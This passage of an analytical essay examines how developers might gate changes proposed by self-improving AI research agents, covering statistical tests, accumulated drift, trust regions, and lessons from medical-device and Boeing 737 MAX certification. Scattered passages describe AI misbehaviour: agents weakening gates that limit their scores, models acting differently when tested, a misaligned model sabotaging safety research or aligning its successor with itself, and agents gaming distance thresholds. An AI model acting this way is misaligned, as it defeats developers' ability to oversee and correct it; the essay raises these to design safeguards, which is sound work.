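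The measured results are also much better than the guarantee. With these settings, the proof allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more. If the current design passes a safety test 95% of the time, a change that lowered the rate to 86% would not count as an error. A developer could set the tolerance at 1 point, but would need roughly 100 times as many questions to show that an equally safe candidate is acceptable.

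### Statistical Gödel Machines

A much older proposal avoids statistical errors by requiring a proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It must first prove that the rewrite is more useful than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The program has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, which for a large neural network would mean practically all of them.

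*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The method limits the chance that, over the whole run, it accepts even one change that isn't an improvement. If the user sets this limit at 5%, the method can allow an error rate of 0.05/[k(k + 1)] on the k-th test, which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are.

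The drawback is that later changes need more evidence to pass. In one simple version of the test, the measured gain on n fresh questions must exceed √(2 ln(1/α)/n), where α is the error rate permitted for that test. With 200 questions, a candidate must gain 19 points to pass the first test and 28 points to pass the tenth. Gao and colleagues tried two gates of this type for 900 rounds each. One accepted three updates and the other accepted none.

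Larger tests make the method usable. With 25,000 questions, a gain of 1.7 points is enough to pass the first test. Wu and colleagues used 25,000 draws per test when they trained an image classifier with learning rates proposed by a program. The first change gained 11.7 points on the images used to select it and 11.9 on images drawn for confirmation, so they adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the selection images, but the gain vanished on the confirmation images, so they rejected it. A greedy gate would have kept both changes. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for all the training, so careful testing can add little time when training is slow. Safety tests that need people to read long transcripts would take far longer.

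A limit on errors over the whole run is less clearly worth having. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program tuned a method for numerical integration. Without confirmation tests, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the limit, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change also made no mistakes, used fewer evaluations than the limit, and reached a slightly higher final success rate. In other simulations, the limit did reduce the share of runs with mistakes, from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But almost all of the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and the final results were worse because it rejected more good changes.

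Wu and colleagues proved that if each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of changes their method will ever accept is finite. A developer who wants the agent to keep improving indefinitely would have to keep making the tests more informative.

Developers also have to decide whether they are certifying a trained model or the procedure that produced it, a distinction made by Wu and colleagues. Even if one trained model tests as safe, training the same design again with different random numbers could produce a worse one. A tested design is a procedure, so one successful run is weak evidence about it. To certify the design, the developer would have to repeat the training several times, which is easy for a model that trains in five minutes but very expensive for a large one.

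Statistical Gödel Machines accept only strict improvements, which works for a performance score. But most useful changes don't make a design safer, so a gate that required each one to raise the safety score would reject nearly everything. On safety tests, a developer can usually require only that a new design be no worse than the current one, within some tolerance, and the tolerated losses can add up over many changes.

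### How small errors add up

If each accepted change independently has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 100 is harmful is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about 0.05%.

Losses within the tolerance add up even when the gate makes no errors. If the developer tolerates a loss of 0.5 percentage points per change, 100 approved changes can take a design from passing 95% of its safety tests to passing 45%. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on medical software that calls this decline bio-creep. The same problem can occur in chains of approved medical devices.

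The developer can detect accumulated losses by comparing each candidate with the original design as well as the current one. If the developer allows a total loss of 5 points from the original, a series of half-point losses will reach the limit after ten changes. The larger loss is also much easier to measure. If two designs give different results on 10% of the test questions, the developer would need about 16,000 questions to distinguish a loss of 0.5 points from no loss, but only about 160 for a loss of 5 points. The second figure is somewhat too low in practice, because a design many changes away from the original will probably differ from it on more questions.

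Distance adds up similarly, but the total depends on direction. A hundred steps of length r in the same direction cover 100r. If the steps go in random directions and there are many possible directions, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 10r, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. With the earlier example's radius of two units, the totals are 200 units and about 20.

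The gate keeps the changes that raise a score, so an agent's steps aren't random, and even a slight common direction matters over a long run. Suppose each step has length r, with a component of 0.1r in a direction the score rewards and the rest random. After 100 steps, the common and random parts have each moved the system about 10r. After 10,000 steps, the common part has moved it 1,000r and the random part about 100r. The random-walk figure is therefore reassuring only for a short search or a very weak preference, and the developer should plan for a total distance closer to that of steps in a straight line.

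### A limit on everything the agent can reach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that limiting each step isn't enough for one important kind of guarantee. Under this guarantee, a learner that chooses from a fixed family of predictors will, with enough examples, come close to the best predictor in that family, whatever the data look like. Wang and colleagues studied agents that can change the family.

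The answer depends on the family's capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by the largest number of examples that its predictors can label in every possible way. A family with a capacity of 100 can fit any labels, even random ones, on some set of 100 examples, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence of how well a predictor will do on new ones. Wang and colleagues proved that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the families the agent could reach, combined, have a finite capacity. If the combined capacity is unlimited, the guarantee fails even when each step is small and each reachable family has a finite capacity.

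They illustrate this with an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so this family has a capacity of d + 1. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever that improves its score. Each increase is the smallest possible, but with 100 training examples the agent can reach degree 99, where it can fit any labels perfectly and the score is no longer informative. Capping the degree in advance prevents this. Switching to a different training algorithm doesn't cause the same problem, because it leaves the family of polynomials unchanged.

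Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. Before looking at the validation data, the developer chooses a family with limited capacity and works out e, the largest gap to expect between the measured error and the true error of any predictor in that family. The developer then accepts a change only if

1. the new predictors stay inside the chosen family, and
2. the measured error falls by at least 2e + τ, where τ is a margin the developer chooses.

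The true error then falls by at least τ with every accepted change. The new predictor's measured error can be too low by at most e and the old one's too high by at most e, so a real improvement of at least τ remains after subtracting both. Because e covers the whole family at once, the developer can reuse the same validation data any number of times, without the guess that TRUST requires. The rule also limits the number of accepted changes. If the true error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20.

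For real AI systems, this guarantee would require far too many validation examples to be practical. Leaving out constant factors, e is about the square root of the family's capacity divided by the number of validation examples. A neural network's capacity is usually at least as large as its number of parameters. For Karpathy's small model, with roughly 50 million parameters, getting e down to 1% would take around 500 billion validation examples. Large networks still generalize well in practice without this guarantee. Limiting capacity also doesn't ensure safety, since a small family of predictors can contain a harmful one.

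The strategy needs the same kind of limit. A cap on each step limits how fast the agent can move, but the guarantee depends on where it could end up. Wang and colleagues found something similar for changes to a training method. Under certain conditions, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data has an upper bound that grows with the total length of all its training steps. A hundred steps of 0.01 add as much to that total as a single step of 1.

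The rule also fails if the agent can alter the gates, since an agent optimizing for higher scores has an incentive to weaken any gate that limits them. Wang and colleagues say that either the gates must stay fixed or any change to them must preserve the same limit. Wu and colleagues likewise put the tests, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach.

### Moving and anchored regions

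In the earlier example of five doublings, the trust region moves with each accepted design, so nothing limits how far the agent can eventually go from the original. The developer could instead use an anchored region, which always measures distance from the original design. With an anchored radius of three units, the agent could double the model at most three times.

Machine learning already uses both moving and anchored regions. Trust region policy optimization uses a moving region, measuring each update from the latest policy. Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty anchored to their starting model to counter emergent misalignment. When a moving region is based on KL divergence, the total divergence from the starting point can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step.

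A moving region makes better use of the evidence, because once the agent is ten changes away from the original design, tests of the latest design are probably more informative about the next one than tests of the original are. But this assumes that the latest design is as safe as its tests indicate. If the gate misses a flaw, the flawed design becomes the standard for later comparisons, and a candidate with the same flaw will look no worse than the current version. An anchored comparison can still reveal the flaw if the original didn't have it and the tests can detect it.

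| Region | Measured from | Furthest reach after 100 steps of length r | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving | Nearest tested design | 100r | A missed flaw becomes the new standard |
| Anchored | Original design | The anchored radius | Progress stops at the edge |
| Anchored, with reviews | Last fully reviewed design | The anchored radius times one plus the number of reviews, up to 100r | Depends on the quality of the reviews |

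The combination in the last row seems the most practical. The developer could allow steps of up to two units within ten units of an anchor, and move the anchor only after a much more thorough review, with outside testers and a period of limited use. A run of 100 steps could then require about 20 full reviews if every step went in the same direction, and far fewer if the steps mostly went back and forth. The number of full reviews would depend on how far the design had drifted rather than how many changes the agent had made.

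The region can also move without changing size. A developer can use the ratio test to decide when to increase the radius, but the test compares a prediction with a result at only one step, so it can't detect that a hundred accurately predicted changes have together produced a dangerous design.

### Whether each model can help align the next

AI developers already face a version of this question between generations of models. If one model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intend, it might help them align its successor, which could help with the one after that. In this case, the region around tested designs moves with each generation, and the latest model also does some of the testing.

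In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, says he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but expects the problem to become much harder. In the discussion that followed, one critic compared aligning successive models to mathematical induction, with existing models as the first case. The critic argued that a new model is less capable than the finished one before it for most of its training, so the older model can help to instil good values early and check that they last. Developers could also learn from any failure and fix it in the next model.

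Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and that it may well work. But he worried that a misaligned model could be an existential threat even without the power to take over the world, because it could sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself instead of with people. He also argued that AI abilities improve smoothly but exponentially, so the gap between each model and the next keeps growing, which would make it harder and harder for the older model to check its successor.

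His critics replied that this depends on the unit. Suppose that successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. The gaps between them are one, two and four hours, but each gap is a single doubling. Combined benchmark scores, and ratings based on how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, had also been rising roughly in a straight line over time. One critic added that if a two-hour task can be split into two one-hour tasks, a model that succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks would complete the two-hour task a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for its successor. This modest difference would be the same for every doubling.

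Hubinger answered that some tasks can't be split like this, and that overseeing a more capable system may be one of them. He also pointed out that revenue from AI had been growing exponentially, which suggests that its practical usefulness had too.

The critics are right that exponential growth in one unit doesn't show that the gap is growing in the sense that matters, but nor does a constant gap in another unit show that oversight will stay equally difficult. The crude distance measure counts each doubling as one unit, so it assumes the critics' answer without evidence. A developer could test more directly whether oversight is getting harder by planting known flaws in new models and recording what share of them the previous model finds. If that share fell from one generation to the next, the radius would need to shrink, regardless of benchmark scores.

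Even a constant gap isn't enough for the induction to work. If each model has a 95% chance of passing on its values intact, and nobody corrects the failures, the values have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The critic's case therefore depends heavily on people noticing and repairing mistakes. Hubinger reported that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, so it could not yet rely on models alone to verify each other's alignment.

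### Harms outside the tests

A gate can certify only what its tests measure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to an average score, and that it doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses or correct a badly chosen objective. If a model shows no harmful behaviour in 25,000 random trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 8,000. At a hundred million uses a day, a rate just under that could mean about 12,000 incidents daily. The 1 in 8,000 bound doesn't apply if none of the trials could have triggered the behaviour.

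OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers can't put a model in every possible situation, so they test it in more limited settings. Models may also behave differently when they recognize they are being tested. OpenAI tries to cover some of the gaps by monitoring models at work and by giving other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. It adds that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

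Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on new models being similar to earlier ones. It argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would make the earlier models a poor guide.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would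 detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but made no redactions.

If a design is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its safety record will be a poor guide to the safety of similar but more capable designs. Research agents look for changes that make a design more capable, so each success removes some of what made the previous design safe. The developer should therefore test for dangerous abilities separately from misbehaviour, and should fully review a design after a large gain in ability, even when the design has hardly changed.

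## What happened when small changes were approved more easily: medical devices and aircraft

For decades, US regulators have reviewed new products less strictly when they resemble approved ones. Manufacturers can sell most medical devices after showing that they are similar to earlier devices, and aircraft makers can get a modified aircraft certified without meeting every current standard. The companies that use these rules compete hard, so their record gives some idea of how a limit on AI designs would hold up under commercial pressure.

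### Clearing a device by comparison

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Congress intended the riskiest class to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Most other devices that need a review take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to one or more "predicates", devices already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it has found only that the new device is at least as safe and effective as its predicates.

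A predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and so may its own predicates, back to devices sold before the law took effect in 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) points out that nobody had systematically assessed those original devices. Congress had meant the route to be temporary, for use while the FDA classified the devices already on sale. In the strategy's terms, the FDA was using a moving trust region whose starting points had not been systematically tested.

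### The ASR hip

In April 2008 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, applied to sell the ASR XL, a hip replacement in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy described the submission as a "line extension" of cups that the FDA had already cleared (DePuy Orthopaedics, 2008). The FDA cleared the ASR XL 86 days later (510k Database). Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the riskiest class of devices, but the FDA had not finished moving that class to premarket approval, so DePuy didn't need a clinical study.

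*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades and counted 95 different devices. The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

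The last link in the chain had a different weakness. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that the FDA compared the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size with those of earlier devices. Each feature resembled one the FDA had cleared before, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate".

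Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that an unusually large number of ASR XL patients needed another operation. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% needed one within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes how wear between the metal surfaces released fine particles into patients' blood, sometimes before they felt any pain. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide the next year. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the higher failure rate was visible in the Australian data after nine months.

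Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. One mesh had 165 ancestors.

Large jumps can also occur within the rules. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, mapped the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found a network of 50 devices that included freezing probes, ultrasonic shears and ordinary forceps. They conclude that a manufacturer can make a big technological leap by combining features of several well-understood devices. This leap didn't end in a disaster like the ASR's. The paper lists 24 recalls of the robot, all in the FDA's middle category of severity.

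### Building on recalled devices

A Class I recall, the FDA's most serious, means that a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. A manufacturer can still use such a device as a predicate. To study whether this matters, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, took the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021 and examined their predicates and the later devices that used them as predicates.

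Kadakia and colleagues could identify predicates for 127 of the recalled devices, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Descendants of recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as descendants of matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a large difference. The association doesn't prove that flaws pass from one device to the next. Some kinds of device are dangerous whoever makes them, so a predicate and its descendants may both be recalled for that reason, and matching may not fully remove this effect. The association is still useful to a developer deciding which designs to trust, whatever its cause.

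If a design on the list of tested designs turns out to be flawed, the developer should remove it and retest everything descended from it. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains that under the 510(k) rules, by contrast, a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled remains a valid predicate unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court ruled against it.

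### The record of cleared devices as a whole

Most devices cleared by comparison have caused no serious trouble. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that came to market from 2008 to 2017 by either route:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
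| Chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Dubin and colleagues had expected the opposite result. The figures show that a rule based on similarity can let through tens of thousands of products with few known disasters, at least when most of the products are fairly harmless. This doesn't mean the lighter review is better, because the FDA reserves premarket approval for the most dangerous devices and often watches them more closely afterwards. More recently, *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices.

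Full review doesn't guarantee a safe device either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes an analysis of 193 high-risk devices that had gone through premarket approval. Most features of the devices and their supporting studies had no significant association with later recalls. Small changes also accumulate on this stricter route, because manufacturers can modify an approved device through supplements, often with little or no clinical evidence. Dubin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50, enough to produce what is essentially a different device.

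The Institute of Medicine's committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and it thought that decades of use gave some confidence in the older devices. But it concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a real test of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it recommended replacing the process. It also found that no data existed that could show whether the process helped or hindered innovation.

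One of the committee's figures suggests that the FDA had come to interpret "equivalent" loosely. In 2005–2007, about 15% of the reviewed submissions for moderate-risk and high-risk devices involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent to an older device. Rejecting only one proposal in 200 does little to keep designs close together, although nearly all of these devices may have been equivalent, since manufacturers may not submit hopeless cases.

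### The rule for changed aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Until the early 1940s, even fitting a different engine meant applying for a new certificate. As standards began to change quickly, regulators came to require a new certificate only for very extensive changes. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), after several decades of small changes, the latest model could be very different from the original while still meeting mostly the standards applied to the original.

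The FAA's remedy was the changed product rule. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* gives its current text. By default, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer can use older standards in three cases:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant, judged together with all relevant earlier changes.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
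- Meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The aircraft rules sensibly guard against drift, because a manufacturer can't make a large change look insignificant by splitting it up. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

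A derivative is therefore cheaper to certify, since the manufacturer can keep much of the old design and its approval. Airlines also save money if their pilots can move to the new model with little extra training. The FAA had a safety reason for the exceptions too, because forcing a manufacturer to redesign parts that have worked well for years can introduce new faults. The FAA thought it made little sense to do so merely to satisfy a newer standard.

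### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised to use up to 15% less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts Boeing's response. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines instead. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

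The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing's application listed 201 significant differences from the previous model. The FAA agreed that the aircraft as a whole had changed significantly, so the latest standards applied unless Boeing could justify an exception. The exceptions then weakened the rule's effect.

The most important exception concerned crew alerts. Since 1982, most new airliners have had a system that shows pilots which faults to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the current standard. It planned to argue that compliance was impractical, and it asked the finance department for help with the "cost story". It also sought support from its authorized representatives, who are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts believe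 that a modern alerting system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both later crashes.

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

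MCAS was originally designed for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only when the aircraft had both a steep angle and a high g-force, and it could move the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from a single angle sensor could now trigger it repeatedly. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

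Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound minor. At a company meeting in 2013, according to the minutes, attendees warned that presenting it as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, and suggested describing it as an addition to an existing system.

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. After the crash, the FAA carried out its own detailed analysis of MCAS for the first time. In a February 2019 draft, it found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

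In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without the pilots' command. It also directs the FAA to require updated safety assessments after significant design changes, the step that failed with MCAS. Another provision barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerts after a two-year deadline. When two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them but required some additional safety features. As of August 2026, the changed product rule still included the exception for impractical requirements.

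### Whether full certification would have prevented the crashes

A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether the 737 MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate. All of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", saying that the easier approval route had let the company leave out modern safety features. A House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, says only that a new certificate might have helped. Republicans on the House committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

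The engineer has the better argument about alerts, since a new aircraft would have had to meet the current standard. But requiring a new certificate wouldn't by itself have ensured that the FAA's engineers knew how powerful MCAS had become. Boeing's 787 was a completely new design and went through full certification, but the FAA grounded it in 2013 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. Investigators found that Boeing hadn't considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA hadn't noticed.

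The A320neo was also a derivative, so modifying an old aircraft doesn't have to end badly. But Boeing's old airframe had little room for the new engines, and Boeing needed MCAS to compensate. A limit on the size of changes can encourage this kind of patch. An AI developer who can't replace an unsuitable component might work around it with filters, extra training and special instructions. Each would be a small change, but together they could make the system harder to understand than a new design.

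An international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the rule did not deal adequately with the cumulative effect of many changes, with how systems interact, or with how pilots would cope. Since 2012 the rule's wording has required manufacturers to show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change" instead of for the whole changed product. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says this only matched existing practice. The panel warned that even a seemingly small change could affect the whole aircraft, including its crew.

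### What an AI developer can take from these cases

An easier route for small changes gives people a reason to call their changes small. DePuy called its change a line extension, and Boeing described its own as an addition to an existing system. The incentive is strongest where a slight difference in classification greatly changes the work required. Under the two-unit limit in the earlier example, a program trains a design measured at 1.9 units and refuses one measured at 2.1, so anyone who can influence the measurement will aim for 1.9. A research agent that learns which proposals get through will tend to do the same, without intending to deceive anyone.

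The developer can reduce this incentive by increasing the amount of testing gradually with distance from the tested design, instead of abruptly at a threshold. It also helps if the team that wants the new design doesn't control how that distance is measured. Boeing's representatives were meant to provide this independence, but they were employed by Boeing.

Regulators in both industries also judged similarity part by part, but the failures came from interactions between parts. Two hundred and one changes make 20,100 possible pairs, too many to review by hand. The ASR XL was new as a whole even though each of its parts looked familiar.

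To avoid this, the developer should measure distance from the nearest complete tested design rather than check each part separately. Suppose three tested designs each differ from the original in one way. One is twice the size, another takes 20 points of its data from a different source, and another has a new attention mechanism. If the developer checked each part separately, they would find nothing untested in a design with all three changes. But the nearest tested design is the one with the new attention mechanism, which is three units away, so a two-unit limit would rule the combination out. This protection is weaker for smaller changes, because two tested changes of one unit each can be combined without leaving the trust region, and the combination could still be harmful.

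Nobody tested long chains of changes as a whole because each manufacturer had to compare its product only with recent ones. The anchored region described earlier would help, but the hip's history shows that the anchor also has to be good. Comparing the ASR XL directly with the three pre-1976 hips would have set a very low standard.

AI developers can retest a complete design much more easily than makers of medical devices or aircraft can. DePuy would have needed hundreds of patients and many months for a trial. An AI developer can run the full set of automated safety tests on every new design, and on the original for comparison, often within hours. A developer can also test interactions between changes directly. The 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found form 190 pairs, and his model takes five minutes to train, so training it once with each pair would take about 16 hours on one machine.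 Doing this with a very large model would cost too much money, but the developer could still test the final combination thoroughly.

Withdrawing a bad design is also easier with AI. Surgeons had to operate again to remove a failed hip implant, whereas a company can switch off a model within minutes if it runs on the company's own servers. The company can't withdraw the model once it has published the weights or someone has stolen them.

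Easy retesting doesn't replace experience in use, which revealed the ASR's failure rate. MedTech Dive reports a study in which new devices had fewer recalls if their predicates were older, perhaps because the worst of the older devices had already left the market. This suggests that a developer should prefer to build on designs with a long record of use. But research agents can replace a design several times a day, so very few of their designs would build up such a record.

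## What is lost by staying near tested designs

Limiting how far changes can move from tested designs would slow an AI developer down, as would waiting for every design to build up a long record of use. How much the limit slows development depends mainly on what share of progress comes from changes too large to fit inside the trust region. The published evidence supports putting that share anywhere from about a tenth to nearly three-quarters.

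### An analysis of 10,469 experiments

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two research agents, built on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The agents had to design a system to recognize collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment they chose a backbone (an existing vision model that turns video frames into numbers), an encoder (a smaller network that combines the frames over time) and settings such as the learning rate. The architecture (the backbone and encoder together) explained 94% of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture explained the rest. On a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75%.

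These shares depend on which options were in the search space, so they don't show that a developer who allowed only changes of settings would give up nearly everything. Suppose an agent tests two architectures equally often. Their average scores are 0.50 and 0.90, and settings typically move a score up or down by 0.05. The variance from architecture is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance from settings is 0.05², or 0.0025, so architecture explains 94% of the total. If an architecture with an average of 0.88 replaces the worse one, architecture explains only 4%, although settings affect scores exactly as much as before.

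Similarly, the six backbones available in Li's data included some that suited the task badly. Designs with one image-only backbone reached only 0.556, while the best design with V-JEPA 2, a video model, scored 0.9245. Among the designs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The shares also depend on how often the agents picked each option. When Li evened this out by taking ten experiments from each architecture, architecture's share fell from 94% to 50%.

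Also, only 1,337 of the 10,469 runs had records complete enough for this kind of analysis. The 94% comes from 838 experiments that ran after Li had fixed a series of bugs, some of which had silently changed what the agents were testing. For a while, for example, the program ignored their choice of loss function. The 75% comes from only 31 experiments with randomly chosen designs.

Switching to V-JEPA 2 would take a developer who had tested only image backbones far from any tested design. But all six backbones already existed, and with five encoders they make only 30 combinations. A developer could test all 30 at the start, and each one that passed would have its own trust region. Developers lose the most from the limit when the better component is one nobody has tested yet.

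### What small edits can achieve

The 11% speedup from Karpathy's autoresearch came from fewer than 3% of the 700 changes its agent tried. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, adds that Shopify head Tobias Lütke ran the program overnight on company data and reported a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. Both agents were free to make large edits, although most of the edits Karpathy's agent kept were small. In a Hacker News exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy described a second round that cut training time from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Part of that gain came from new architectural code, including an extra connection between layers, which the agent wrote after Karpathy told it to look for ideas in a public project.

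That project was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified each record by how original its idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas gave a speedup of about 21-fold, which leaves about 1.5-fold for the deeper ones. Because speedups multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives shallow and moderate ideas 89%.

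However, a change's originality doesn't measure its distance from tested designs. Copying a very different architecture from a published paper could count as shallow. Muon, a new training method that METR rated a breakthrough, did not change the model's architecture. The records also omit every idea that failed, and the model has only 124 million parameters.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent improved an unusual image classifier over about 100 experiments. Accuracy on the first benchmark rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, and 79.5% of that gain came from the first change the agent kept, which added a feedforward layer to every block. Nearly all transformers have such layers, so a developer who started from a conventional tested design would already have had them.

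The agent then reached a plateau. In one stretch of 29 experiments it found only six improvements, worth 0.17 points each on average. Progress picked up after Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers and let it change the code as well as the settings, but they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which one helped.

A very tight limit could remove the reason to use a research agent. The survey *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which conventional optimizers consistently beat language-model agents within a fixed search space. The gap narrowed considerably when the agents could edit the training code freely.

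### Where efficiency gains came from

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. An earlier estimate put the gain for language models at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which innovations were responsible. They removed improvements from a small Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) one at a time, and compared it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Their reconstruction reaches 3,360-fold:

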